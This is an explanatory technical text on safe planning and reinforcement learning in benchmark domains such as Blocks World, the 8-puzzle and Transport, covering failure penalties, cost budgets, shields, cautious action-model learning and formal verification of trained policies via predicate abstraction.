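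Under the strictest requirement, that no run may ever fail, it makes no difference whether the harm comes from the action rules or from a failure condition. Schmalz and Jain show how to turn a pure avoidance task into an ordinary task with a goal. They make each failed state a trap that the agent cannot leave, then add an artificial goal as one possible outcome of every action outside the traps. Each of these actions gives the agent another chance to reach the goal, so an agent that never fails must eventually reach it, provided that every possible outcome of an endlessly repeated action occurs at some point. An agent that might enter a trap could get stuck there before reaching the goal. A policy that is certain to reach the artificial goal therefore exists exactly when the original task has a safe policy.

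### Three blocks in full

In the version without a robot hand, an example with three blocks is small enough to work through on paper. It has 13 configurations: six towers of three blocks, six with a stack of two beside a single block, and one with all three blocks on the table. In this example, the last configuration is the failure.

The other 12 fall into three separate groups of four. One group contains these configurations:

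- the tower A on B on C
- B on C, with A beside them
- B on A, with C beside them
- the tower C on B on A

Each configuration in the list is one move away from the next. Block B is in the middle of both towers and on top of both two-block stacks, so it never touches the table. B can move only when nothing is on it, and in this group the other two blocks are then already on the table, so moving B there too would be unsafe. The other groups have the same structure, with A or C in place of B.

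Reversing a tower stays within a group and takes three moves, as in the original puzzle. The first section showed that Sussman's anomaly has no safe solution under this rule. This is because it starts with C on A, in the group where C must stay off the table, but its goal has C on the table at the bottom of the tower.

Safety conflicts with the goal here even though every action has its intended effect. All 12 configurations are safe states, since the agent can take one block off a tower and put it back forever.

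The hazard is that a moved block sometimes drops onto the table instead of landing where it should. If the agent is moving a single block from the table onto a stack, a dropped block returns to the table and the agent can try again. Moving the top block of the two-block stack onto the single block is dangerous, because a drop leaves all three blocks on the table. Reversing a tower requires this move. An agent that makes it commits a fault, because it chooses, in a safe state, an action that can have an unsafe outcome.

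Each group of four now splits into two pairs, a tower and the configuration that remains after the agent takes off its top block. There are 132 ways to pick a start and a different goal from the 12 configurations, and the share that an agent can solve with certainty shrinks quickly:

| Rules | Solvable with certainty |
|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 132 of 132 |
| Three blocks on the table count as failure | 36 of 132 |
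| The same, and moved blocks may drop | 12 of 132 |

The last row assumes that if the agent keeps trying, a block will not drop every time. All 12 configurations are still safe states, so the additional hazard has not made the agent less safe, but the agent can now solve only a third of the problems it could solve without that hazard.

Only the middle move is dangerous, so if it ends in a drop one time in four, the plan fails with probability 25 percent. Under a 30 percent limit on the failure probability, the agent is again allowed to reverse the tower.

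### More blocks, more room

A limit on the number of blocks on the table doesn't always put safety in conflict with the goal, as it does in this example. Suppose a fourth block, D, stands on the table beside the others, and failure means having four blocks on the table. Sussman's anomaly, with C directly on the table in the goal, is then solvable again. The agent puts B on D to make room on the table, puts C down, moves B onto C and finally moves A onto B. This takes four moves instead of three. If no blocks are dropped, an agent can get from any of the 72 safe configurations to any other.

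The conflict returns when the agent can drop blocks. When it lifts B off D to put it on C, three blocks are already on the table, and if B falls there are four. No other order of moves avoids this risk. Under these rules, the 72 configurations form three groups of 24, and the start and the goal are in different groups. If there is a fifth block E on the table and failure occurs at five, the agent can solve the anomaly with certainty even with drops. It first puts E on D, and then has enough room to put C on the table, B on C and A on B.

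The six- and eight-block instances of Vinzent and colleagues also set the limit one below the number of blocks, so the hazard does not put any goal out of reach. The agent may need a detour, but it can always get safely from one permitted configuration to another. Failed moves in these instances don't drop anything, which makes the task easier still. A policy that fails on them has made an avoidable mistake, which is what a test should reveal.

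Under a stricter limit, where two blocks on the table already count as a failure, the six towers are the only allowed states in the three-block puzzle. From a tower, the agent can only put the top block on the table, which is a failure. Without an action for waiting, no policy is safe unless the agent starts at its goal.

### Whether the goal is worth a risk

A failure condition does not determine whether safety or the goal should take priority when the two conflict. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who crosses a road although a meteorite might strike. Anyone who insisted on certainty would never cross, and it would make little sense to "repair" the decision to walk. Their method assumes that the user wants the best policy among the safe ones, so it counts every avoidable risk as an error. This assumption fits 12 of the 13 domains in their experiments. They suggest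 a limit on the failure probability as a more general alternative, but leave the search for faults under such a limit to future work.

Schmalz and Jain instead remove the goal. In their version of the video game Flappy Bird, a bird moves up or down and must avoid fixed obstacles. Each move may or may not also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right-hand edge, it reappears on the left, so the flight never ends. Survival is the only objective, so it cannot conflict with reaching a goal. They treat domains that do have a goal in much the same way, by letting the agent stay at the goal indefinitely once it gets there, so for judging safety the goal is like any other state where nothing bad happens.

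### Who writes the failure condition

In all these domains, a person decides what counts as a failure, and some of these choices have better reasons behind them than others. The load limit on the bridge represents something that could matter outside the puzzle. There is no such reason to keep tile 5 out of the top right-hand corner, since Vinzent and colleagues chose the tile and the cell at random. An arbitrary rule can still be a good test of whether a policy respects a rule. But it provides no evidence that people can put the harms they care about into a formula, because the researchers started with a formula and defined any state that satisfies it as a failure.

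Such choices tend to last because researchers reuse existing domains. *RDDL Tutorial ICAPS 2018* (2018), slides on a language for describing planning problems that involve chance, says that designing a domain takes a lot of time, so everyone uses the existing ones, and that researchers also need common problems to compare their methods. It lists Exploding Blocksworld among several variants of Blocks World and calls them difficult, but asks "where to apply solutions???" The safety versions have spread the same way. Jain and colleagues took Blocks World and the sliding tiles from earlier work on verification, and Cascioli and colleagues then used Jain and colleagues' collection. Schmalz and Jain enlarged the instances for their 2026 experiments and added Flappy Bird because the existing domains hardly ever triggered the worst case of the algorithm they wanted to examine.

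## Training an agent to reach the goal without failing

In a domain with a hazard, an agent has to learn to reach the goal while avoiding the hazard. In most studies of these domains, the agent learns both from a single reward, which is positive when the agent reaches the goal and negative when it fails. The results vary widely between domains, and a penalty for failure, however large, does not guarantee safety.

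### The usual recipe

Vinzent and colleagues trained their networks in simulation with deep Q-learning, giving a positive reward in goal states and a negative one in failed states. Jain and colleagues describe combining rewards this way as a common substitute for the real objective when reaching the goal has to be traded off against safety. Because a single reward covers both reaching the goal and avoiding failure, Q-learning needs no changes.

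An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal of a larger instance by chance, so in some cases Vinzent and colleagues added mild reward shaping. The agent then also earned a reward for achieving a single part of the goal, such as putting one block in its final place. With this shaping, value has to spread back only from the nearest partial success.

Shaping can mislead an agent if the extra rewards are too large. Suppose the goal is worth 100, the discount factor is 0.95, and the agent earns 10 every time it puts B on C. The agent can then earn about 97 in total by taking B off and putting it back forever, more than the 95 it would get for reaching the goal on its next move. With a bonus of 1, the loop is worth less than 10. Even a small bonus can lead the agent away from the goal for a while, as a bonus for putting A on B would in Sussman's anomaly.

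The team merged actions to keep its action lists short, because with longer lists the networks had often picked actions that did not apply. In the 8-puzzle, a separate action for each tile and each pair of neighbouring cells would give 192 actions. The merged version has only left, right, up and down, and the position of the gap determines which tile moves. In Blocks World with six blocks, the four standard actions become 72 when each block and pair of blocks has its own version, and merging reduces these to seven. With a shorter list, the network has fewer scores to learn and the agent tries each action more often, but the network has to learn that the same action can have different effects in different states.

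Even with four directions, a third of the choices, averaged over the nine positions of the gap, are impossible because they would push a tile from outside the frame. Removing inapplicable actions before the policy picks the highest-scoring one avoids this. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, argue that without this filter the network also has to learn which actions apply in which state, which makes training harder than necessary. The 2022 networks had no such filter because it complicates the proof of safety.

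The filter can also reveal that a network was safe only because its runs stopped early. Vinzent and Hoffmann checked the 2022 networks with and without the filter. Without it, one 8-puzzle network was safe because its runs stopped at an impossible move. When the filter forced the network to keep moving, some runs reached the forbidden cell. The network was trained without the filter, so this result does not show how well a network trained with it would do. But a safety result is hard to interpret unless researchers report how they treated impossible moves.

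### Why a penalty guarantees nothing

Suppose an agent can choose between a 5-step route that fails 5 percent of the time and a 20-step route that never fails. The goal is worth 100, a failure costs 100, and the discount factor is 0.95. If any failure happens on the last step, the two routes are worth:

- short route: 0.95⁵ × (95 − 5) = 69.6
- certain route: 0.95²⁰ × 100 = 35.8

Unlike the truck example in the first section, this calculation also discounts the first step, but that lowers both values by the same factor. The agent takes the risky route because it has the higher average return, so Q-learning has worked as intended.

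To find the penalty P at which the routes are equally good, set

0.95⁵ × (95 − 0.05 P) = 0.95²⁰ × 100.

The solution is about 973, so the penalty for failure has to be almost ten times the reward for reaching the goal before the agent prefers the certain route. The penalty has to be larger when failures are rarer. It has to exceed about 5,270 if the short route fails 1 percent of the time, and about 53,600 if it fails once in a thousand runs.

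The required penalty also depends on the discount factor, which has nothing to do with the hazard. For the original pair of routes, raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the required penalty to about 180, less than a fifth of its value at 0.95. With no discounting, the certain route is better even without a penalty.

In a finite problem with a safe route to the goal, a large enough penalty for failure makes the best policy a safe one. Calculating that penalty requires the failure probabilities and route lengths, which the agent is supposed to learn by trial and error. A very large penalty also causes trouble if the user would accept some risk. If the 5 percent route is the only way to the goal, a penalty above 1,900 gives it a negative expected value, so the agent does better by never setting off.

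The size of the penalty also has no effect until the agent has failed at least once, because until then the agent has no reason to avoid the risky route. The agent has a 36 percent chance of making twenty trips along the 5 percent route without failing, and about a 37 percent chance of making a thousand trips without failing along a route where one trip in a thousand fails.

### How 26 trained policies performed

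Putrich and colleagues report goal and failure rates for 26 networks trained with Q-learning, which they call teachers because they then trained other networks to imitate them. The domains come from Jain and colleagues' collection. Where an existing network did poorly, the team trained new ones and kept those with the highest average reward in runs from 10,000 sampled starts. Like training, this selection favours a high average reward, so it can favour a policy that takes risks.

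| Domain | Policies | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World, 4 and 6 blocks | 4 | 94–100% | 0% |
| Transport | 2 | 98–99% | 0% to under 1% |
| Beluga, a simplified Airbus logistics problem | 3 | 88–96% | 3–11% |
| One-way road, deterministic | 3 | 69–99% | under 1% to 30% |
| One-way road with ice | 2 | 81–93% | 6–18% |
| One-way road with ice and parking | 3 | 71–91% | 4–9% |
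| Two-way road, deterministic | 3 | 55–100% | 0% to under 1% |
| Two-way road with ice | 3 | 77–98% | under 1% |
| Two-way road with ice and parking | 3 | 0–93% | under 1% to 48% |

On average, the policies reached the goal in 83 percent of runs and failed in 6 percent. Seven of the 26 had no failures in the sample, though this does not prove they are safe. Results varied widely by domain. The four Blocks World policies never failed, while the policy for the largest icy one-way road failed in 18 percent of runs. The worst policy, for the medium-sized two-way road with ice and parking, failed in 48 percent of runs and neither failed nor reached the goal in the rest.

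The kind of hazard seems to matter more than the number of states, which does not explain these differences. The smallest Beluga instance has about ten thousand states and a failure rate of 10 percent, while the six-block instances have at least ten billion states and no failures. In Blocks World, the agent can avoid the failed state by skipping one move at the last moment. On the roads, it has to slow down several steps ahead, so the penalty comes long after the decision that caused it.

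Some of the failures on the icy one-way road may have been unavoidable, since no policy is safe on that road without a parking action. A safe policy does exist for the deterministic one-way road, but the trained network still failed in 30 percent of runs on the largest instance. On the same instance, one of the imitating networks failed in about 10 percent of runs and reached the goal in about 89 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the imitating network, because the team picked the best of several. Even so, much of the trained network's failure rate must have come from its training rather than from the road.

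In the two-way road tests, the policies for the medium and large icy roads reached the goal in 98 and 77 percent of runs without the parking action, but in none with it. An extra action cannot make the best possible policy worse, so the learning must have gone wrong, though it is unclear how.

### What other methods need to know

Three other approaches replace the fixed penalty with something stricter. They differ mainly in how much domain knowledge they require before training.

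| Method | Needed beforehand | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A simulator that reports failures | None for any single run |
| Cost budget | A simulator that reports costs, and a limit on the average | Average cost within the limit, if training finds a policy that meets it |
| Shield | Every possible outcome of every action, and the failure condition | No failure from a safe state, even during training, if the action model is correct |
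| Cautious model learning | The state variables, the list of actions and the general form of their rules | Every planned action applies and has the predicted result |

### Cost budgets

With a cost budget, the user states how much failure is acceptable instead of guessing a penalty. A common method adjusts the penalty during training, raising it while the average cost is above the budget and lowering it when the average cost is below.

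In the route example, suppose each failure has a cost of 1 and the limit on the average cost is 0.01 per run, without discounting. Always taking the short route breaks the limit, since its average cost is 0.05. But an agent that picks the short route at random in one run out of five, and the certain route otherwise, has an average cost of 0.01. Its average reward is 43.4, compared with 35.8 for the certain route, so this mixture is the best policy within the limit. The agent therefore still takes a 5 percent risk of failure in about a fifth of its runs, even though the user limited the average risk to 1 percent.

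A budget of zero would exclude the short route. But during training the agent can only estimate its average cost from sampled runs, and if none of those runs fails, the estimate is zero. All 26 policies above came from Q-learning on rewards, so their failure rates don't show how well a budget would work on the same roads.

### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it. To build one, a program finds the safe states using the worst-case calculation from the first section. In a safe state, the shield blocks every action that could lead to an unsafe state. At least one action always remains, because otherwise the state would not be safe.

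The agent can use ordinary Q-learning with the shield, taking the maximum only over permitted actions. If it starts in a safe state and the action model is correct, it never fails, even on its first trial. In the route example, the shield blocks the short route, so the agent learns the certain one whatever the penalty or discount factor.

A shield keeps the agent from failing but does not guide it to the goal. In the three-block puzzle with dropping blocks, the shield allows only one move in each state, which is either to take the top block off a tower or to put it back, depending on the state, so training cannot change what the agent does.

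The main practical difficulty is that the largest road instances have at least 10⁴⁴ states, too many for any program to list the safe ones. Sometimes a formula can replace the list. On a road without ice, for example, a truck at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 more locations to stop. A truck that accelerates from speed 2 covers three locations in that step and needs three more to stop, so the shield should allow this only if there are at least six locations ahead. If the brakes can fail any number of times in a row, no distance is long enough to guarantee a stop.

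Another option is to search ahead from the current state whenever the agent proposes an action. The studies of these domains described so far tested policies without a shield. However, when Jain and colleagues looked for avoidable mistakes in finished policies, they measured how much computation such a search would need. They could often decide quickly whether a state was safe, probably because the search does not have to find a way to the goal.

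The shield's guarantee holds only if the model is correct. If the modeller assumes that blocks never drop, the shield for the three-block puzzle lets the agent move the top block of a two-block stack onto the single block, and the agent fails the first time that block drops. The shield's behaviour does not reveal the error before the failure.

### Learning the rules cautiously

If no action model is available, the agent can try to learn one. Roni Stern and Brendan Juba published a method for doing this safely in 2017, and several later papers have extended it. The most recent extension is NOAM, a system for domains with numerical quantities such as fuel or load. Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues tested it on nine planning domains in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (2026).

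"Safe" has a narrower meaning in this work than in the rest of the literature on these domains. An action model is safe if every action in any plan made with it can be applied and leads to the predicted state. There is no failure condition. If the agent attempts an inapplicable action, the action has no effect and the agent can carry on.

For true-or-false facts, the method initially treats everything that was true when an action first succeeded as a requirement for that action. If the agent first unstacks C from A while A is on the table, the model requires the lower block to be on the table. When the agent later unstacks a block higher up in a tower, the model drops that requirement. The model is too strict at first and becomes more permissive each time an action succeeds in a new kind of situation.

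Numeric limits work similarly. If a truck has crossed a bridge with loads of 0 and 3 tonnes, the safe model allows any load in between but nothing above 3. Failed attempts do not extend this range. If an attempt with 10 tonnes failed, the limit could still be 3.1 tonnes or 9, so the agent cannot be certain about 4 tonnes. Mordoch and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of linear limits, the largest range certain to be allowed is the smallest convex region that contains all the successes.

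The safe model may allow too few actions to solve any problem, so NOAM keeps a second, optimistic model that also learns from failed attempts. This model sets the limit halfway between the nearest successful attempt and the nearest failed one, which is 6.5 tonnes in this example. For each new problem, NOAM searches for a plan with the safe model first and uses the optimistic model only if it finds none. If neither works, it explores, prioritizing actions whose applicability it cannot yet predict.

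The team gave the system 80 training problems per domain and then tested each model separately on 20 new ones, repeating this with five different splits. The safe model never produced a plan that failed. In Driverlog, a transport domain with drivers and trucks, it solved 53 percent of the test problems, while the optimistic model solved all of them. In a satellite-control domain, the safe model solved 24 percent and the optimistic model 71 percent, and the safe model recognised only 7 percent of the cases in which an action applied. The safe model did better in a task based on the video game Minecraft, in which the agent has to craft a pogo stick. It solved 81 percent of the problems, while the optimistic model solved 24 percent and produced plans that failed in the other 76 percent.

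In a related Minecraft task, caution protected the agent from a mistake in what it had learned. Crafting adds four sticks to the agent's supply, but during training the agent had crafted sticks only when it had none. Both the safe model and the optimistic model therefore learned that crafting sets the number of sticks to four. The mistake did no harm in the safe model, which also required the agent to have no sticks before crafting. The optimistic model lacked that condition and made wrong predictions whenever the agent already had sticks.

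Mordoch and colleagues also compared NOAM with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on the two Minecraft tasks. PPO ran with inapplicable actions removed and under the same training limits. It solved 61 percent of the wooden-sword problems and 1 percent of the pogo-stick problems, compared with 96 and 81 percent for NOAM's safe model. But PPO needs fewer assumptions than NOAM, which requires actions with a single outcome, a full view of the state, and rules made up of simple conditions and linear formulas. NOAM would not work in a Blocks World where blocks sometimes drop, although Juba and Stern published a version in 2022 for domains where outcomes depend on chance.

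The exploration is not safe in the sense used elsewhere. The agent may make up to 50,000 unsuccessful attempts on a single training problem, and the team writes that risky actions are unavoidable while it is learning. This is acceptable when an unsuccessful attempt has no effect. But if a bridge collapses under an overloaded truck, the agent could learn from an attempt above the limit only by destroying the bridge. Used alone, the safe model could avoid this by learning only from successful crossings, such as a human driver's, but it would never permit a heavier load than that driver had carried.

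### Correcting the agent with a verifier

A researcher who already has an action model can also use it to find the agent's mistakes during training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* (Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues, 2026; presented in July 2025) tests this on Sokoban and on Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. When the agent's policy goes wrong, a verification tool produces a counterexample, a concrete case of the error, and the network receives it as a correction. The team compares the tool to the expert who shows a learner what to do in imitation learning. An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning Through Imitation by Using Formal Verification*, also used formal methods to find weaknesses in the learned model and help training settle on a solution.

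The approach addresses rare failures directly. An agent that learns only by trial may need thousands of runs before it first encounters a failure with a probability of one in a thousand, while a verifier can search the model for a failing run. Raviv and colleagues report higher success rates, safer policies and up to 70 percent fewer training episodes. Training with fewer episodes is not necessarily faster, however, because the verifier also needs computing time.

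A correction changes the network's weights rather than blocking actions as a shield does, so fixing the decision in one state can spoil it in another. The corrected policy is therefore known to be safe only once a verifier has checked all its possible runs and found no further counterexample.

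## Proving that a trained policy never fails

A trained network can pass 50,000 sampled runs and still fail on the next one. Only a proof that covers every possible run from every permitted start can rule this out. Such a proof is hard because the larger instances have too many states to list, and because even a single decision of a neural network is difficult to analyse for a whole range of inputs. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues proposed policy predicate abstraction, which deals with both problems. It groups states, keeps only the moves between groups that the policy can make, and looks for a path from a start to a failure.

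### Grouping states

A predicate is a condition that is either true or false in each state, such as "the load is at least 3". Given a list of predicates, an abstract state is one combination of truth values and stands for all the concrete states that share it. Ten predicates give at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abstract states, however many concrete states there are.

An abstract transition leads from group A to group B if A contains at least one state where the policy picks an action that can lead into B. If an action has several possible outcomes, each outcome produces its own transitions, so the abstraction also covers actions that go wrong.

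The verifier starts with every group that contains a permitted start state and follows the abstract transitions until it finds no new groups. If none of the groups it has reached contains a failed state, the policy is safe. This is because replacing each state in a real run with its group always gives a path of abstract transitions, since one real step between two groups is enough to define a transition between them. A failing run would therefore have led the verifier to a group that contains a failed state.

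An abstract path to failure does not prove that the policy can fail. The path can enter a group of states through one state and leave through another, but a real run cannot jump between the two.

### A truck at a bridge

In a small example, a truck starts at a depot in front of a bridge with zero, one or two packages and can carry up to five. The action "load" adds one package, and "drive" takes the truck onto the bridge. Both apply only at the depot. The truck fails if it is on the bridge with three or more packages. The policy loads if the truck has fewer than two packages and otherwise drives, so the truck always drives onto the bridge with exactly two packages and never fails.

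Suppose the verifier has only one predicate, the failure condition. This divides the 12 concrete states into three failed ones and nine others. One of the nine is the depot with a load of 3, from which the policy would drive onto the bridge and fail. The abstraction therefore has a transition from "not failed" to "failed", and since every start state is in "not failed", the verifier raises an alarm. The alarm is false because no run reaches the depot with a load of 3.

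Adding the predicate "the load is at least 3" separates the harmless states from the dangerous ones:

| Group | Concrete states | Where the policy can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Load 0 to 2, at the depot or on the bridge | Light |
| Heavy | Load 3 to 5, at the depot | Failed |
| Failed | Load 3 to 5, on the bridge | Nowhere |

All start states are in the light group. From there the policy can raise the load from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2, or drive off with two packages, and each of these moves leads to a state in the same group. The transition from heavy to failed still exists, but no transition leads from the light group to the heavy group, so the policy is safe. The same two predicates would be enough if the truck could carry five thousand packages.

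The proof depends on the policy. Ordinary predicate abstraction, which Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi published in 1997, keeps every transition that any action allows. In this example, it would include loading a third package, which leads from light to heavy and then to failure. The resulting warning would be correct for a policy that loads the third package, but this policy never does.

### Testing one transition

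In a real instance a group can contain billions of states, so the verifier cannot go through them one by one. It instead writes each possible transition as a set of constraints and passes them to an SMT solver. Let n be the load and b the position, with 0 for the depot and 1 for the bridge, and let n′ and b′ be their values after the action. With the failure condition as the only predicate, driving leads from "not failed" to "failed" if these constraints have a common solution:

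- the loads n and n′ lie between 0 and 5, and the positions b and b′ are 0 or 1
- b = 0 or n < 3, so the truck has not failed yet
- b = 0, so driving is possible
- b′ = 1 and n′ = n, which is the effect of driving
- b′ = 1 and n′ ≥ 3, so the truck has now failed
- the policy picks "drive"

All but the last are routine in program verification. For the last, the solver needs the whole network as constraints. Suppose a network with a single hidden neuron represents the truck's policy. The neuron outputs h = max(0, n − 1), "drive" scores h, and "load" scores 0.5. With no package or one package, h is 0 and loading wins. With two, h is 1 and driving wins. The last constraint then becomes

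h = max(0, n − 1) and h > 0.5.

The load n = 3 satisfies everything, which is the false alarm from before.

The maximum makes larger networks hard to analyse. For each hidden neuron, the solver has to handle two cases, one where the sum inside is positive and one where the output is zero. Two layers of 16 neurons allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of cases, and two layers of 64 allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but in the 2022 experiments the general-purpose solver Z3 was fast enough for only a few of the abstractions.

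Vinzent and colleagues therefore used Marabou, a solver specialised in networks of this kind. Marabou works with real numbers, so it allows a load of 2.5 packages. This relaxation can only add solutions, since every whole number is also a real number. If there is no solution in real numbers, the transition does not exist. For example, loading leads from light to heavy only if n ≤ 2 and n + 1 ≥ 3, which leaves n = 2. But the network selects loading only if n is below 1.5, so no real number meets all three conditions, and the verifier can discard the transition.

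If Marabou does find a solution, it may contain a fraction, such as n = 3.4 for the driving question. The verifier then applies branch and bound by running the same query twice, once with n ≤ 3 and once with n ≥ 4. The first query has the solution n = 3, so the transition exists. If every branch ends without a solution, the transition does not exist.

The verifier runs faster checks first. If driving cannot lead from one group to the other under any policy, the verifier can skip the network. Marabou's calculations can also rule out cases for some neurons in advance. For example, if n is at least 3, n − 1 is always positive, so only one case remains for the truck's neuron. Vinzent and colleagues used such results to simplify queries for Z3, which often helped, but using branch and bound instead of Z3 for every query about the network helped far more.

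### The 2022 experiments

The researchers tested the method on Racetrack and on their modified versions of Blocks World, the 8-puzzle and Transport. They verified networks of all three sizes, from 16 to 64 neurons per layer, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per verification. At this stage people still had to supply the predicates. The researchers used thresholds of the form "this variable is at least c" and added more step by step until the abstraction distinguished every concrete state.

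In Blocks World with six and eight blocks, the method proved all start states safe once the predicates described everything except the cost counters. In the 8-puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe, many of them with fewer predicates. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, which made the abstraction a copy of the original problem.

The number of predicates had a large effect on the running time, and proofs were fastest with an intermediate number. With very few predicates, each group of states is large and the solver has to analyse the network over a wide range of inputs, while very many predicates create a huge number of groups. With a fine enough abstraction, verifying a policy could take less time than analysing the domain without a policy, because a fixed policy reaches far fewer states than all possible behaviours do.

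Two simpler methods served as comparisons. Explicit enumeration runs the policy from every start state and records each state it can reach. It took less than a second per network in Racetrack, which has few states, but ran out of memory on every other instance. Bounded checking uses a solver to check whether any one-step run fails, then any two-step run, and so on. Its constraints contain a separate copy of the network for every step, whereas policy predicate abstraction needs at most one copy at a time.

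Bounded checking was good at finding short failing runs. It found three-step runs for all three Racetrack networks, a two-step run for one 8-puzzle network, and single-step runs for two Transport networks. The Transport checks took 57 seconds for the smaller network and almost six hours for the larger. But within 12 hours, bounded checking never got beyond six steps in Blocks World, seven in the 8-puzzle or two in Transport, and it doesn't show whether longer runs fail.

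The figure for the 8-puzzle is less impressive than it looks because the networks never reach the goal, which is why *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) left the puzzle out of its experiments. The proofs show that the networks keep one tile out of one cell, but not that they can do so while solving the puzzle.

### Finding the predicates automatically

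Having to pick predicates by hand is a serious limitation, since the method is fast only with a suitable set. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice with counterexample-guided refinement, an established technique in program verification. The verifier starts with no predicates, builds the abstraction and searches it for a path to failure. If there is none, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the verifier checks whether a real run matches the path, which would prove the policy unsafe. If no run matches, it adds predicates that explain the mismatch and repeats the process.

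The verifier begins each check by ignoring the network and testing whether the actions on the path could lead from any allowed starting state to failure. In the truck's false alarm, the only action is driving, and a truck that starts with at most two packages cannot fail that way. The verifier then works backwards from the failure. Driving ends in failure exactly when the load was at least 3 beforehand, so the verifier adds the predicate "the load is at least 3", which completed the proof above.

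The network can also cause false alarms. Suppose the state also records whether it is day or night, every run starts and ends by day, and the policy would load a third package at night. The light group now contains a night state with two packages, from which the policy moves to the heavy group and then to failure. A truck that starts by day with two packages could carry out the same actions, so the path passes the check that ignores the network. But when the verifier runs the policy from that start, the policy drives instead of loading. The verifier compares the two states, finds that they differ only in the time of day, and adds the predicate "it is night". In the new abstraction, no path leads from the daytime starts to failure.

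This comparison of two states, called witness splitting, solved three more instances than a cruder method that separates the mismatching state from every other state. Neither method needs constraints with several copies of the network, because the verifier tries only one real run for each abstract path. The verifier can therefore miss a real failure in a given round. However, each round separates at least two states that were in the same group, and the number of states is finite, so the procedure always ends with a correct answer if it has enough time and memory.

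With the same limits of 12 hours and 4 GB, the automated method proved 14 of 27 networks safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. Much of this success came from having the verifier first explore groups whose truth values resemble those of a failed state. For one eight-block network, this search order cut the time to find a failing run from eight hours to under three minutes.

For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a leading general-purpose verification tool. Its algorithms found failing runs for the same six unsafe networks, and did so faster for three of them, but did not prove any network safe. General-purpose tools can therefore be a good choice for finding short failures, but the proofs required a method built for neural networks.

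All six failures happened within four steps. In Transport, failure took only one action. The truck started next to the bridge with too many packages on board and drove across instead of unloading first.

Proofs still took much longer as the networks grew. For one set of four-block policies, the time rose from about six minutes with 16 neurons per layer to seven hours with 64. Four blocks have only 125 arrangements, but these networks also take cost counters as input, which multiply the number of states.

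### Policies that skip inapplicable actions

The networks in these experiments had no filter for inapplicable actions. In 2024 Vinzent and Hoffmann extended the method to policies with such a filter. They also switched from pure avoidance to the reach-avoid task, but the switch did not change any verdict.

The filter complicates the constraints. For the policy to pick an action, each competing action must now either have a lower score, as it would without the filter, or not apply. An action with several variants, such as stacking any of six blocks onto another, fails to apply only if every variant has at least one unmet condition. Listing every way this could happen for six variants with four conditions each would take 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead wrote one short constraint for each variant, requiring that either the competing score is lower or one of that variant's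 four conditions is unmet. Together, these six constraints are equivalent to the long list. They also removed conditions whose truth the current group already determines.

Without these improvements, the verifier finished 7 of the 27 networks, and with them it finished 18. One four-block network went from eleven and a half hours to 40 seconds. The results can be set beside those from 2023, which concern the same networks without a filter:

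| Instance | Networks | No filter: safe / unsafe / undecided | Filter: safe / unsafe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 1 |
| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 3 |
| 8 blocks | 6 | 1 / 1 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 5 |
| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 6 / 0 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
| Total | 27 | 14 / 6 / 7 | 8 / 10 / 9 |

The Blocks World results still hold with the filter, which made no safe network unsafe and only left more cases undecided. In the 8-puzzle, every network is unsafe once it has to keep moving, including the two that the 2023 experiments had proved safe.

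### Decision trees instead of neurons

The abstraction works for any policy, not only neural networks, as long as a solver can tell whether the policy makes a given transition. Jain and colleagues used it to verify policies made of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the load is below 3, and outputs a number. For each action, the policy adds up the numbers from many trees, and it picks the action with the highest total.

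Their solver, Veritas, analyses such trees quickly but accepts only a separate range for each variable, such as 2 ≤ x < 5, so it cannot directly handle a condition that links variables, such as y − x = 3. The team therefore added trees that impose a penalty when the values violate the condition. The penalty equals the difference between the highest and lowest totals that the original trees could produce. The action under test then cannot have the highest total in a state that violates the condition, so any solution that Veritas finds satisfies it. The team handled inapplicable actions with similar penalties.

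For conditions on whole numbers, this needs an extra tree for every combination of values that violates the condition. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition, but conditions in planning domains usually have only a few.

The researchers trained the trees to imitate neural policies and report similar quality. Verifying the trees was typically several orders of magnitude faster. Veritas was also at least ten times faster than the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi, except on the smallest Blocks World instances, where Gurobi was competitive. The advantage over nuXmv was less clear, because each approach did well on different instances. The researchers also applied the method to real-valued variables for the first time, checking whether a robot could drive into a wall a given number of steps ahead.

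### Bounding the probability of failure

All of these proofs treat a rare failure the same as a common one. In 2026 Vinzent and colleagues extended the method to probabilities, which produced the first section's estimate of 17 to 19 percent for a four-block policy. The new verifier tightens upper and lower limits on the maximum failure probability. The abstraction gives an upper limit because it contains every real run and perhaps some impossible ones. For a lower limit, the verifier collects real failing runs and adds up their probabilities.

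This makes alarms harder to check. If the limit is 20 percent, one failing run with a probability of 5 percent does not exceed it, but five such runs together do if they all begin in the same state. The probabilities of runs from different starting states cannot be added this way, so an abstract group of starting states can raise a false alarm even if every run counted is real. In that case, the verifier adds predicates that separate the starting states. For eight of the 32 cases in the experiments, it had to collect more than ten thousand abstract paths.

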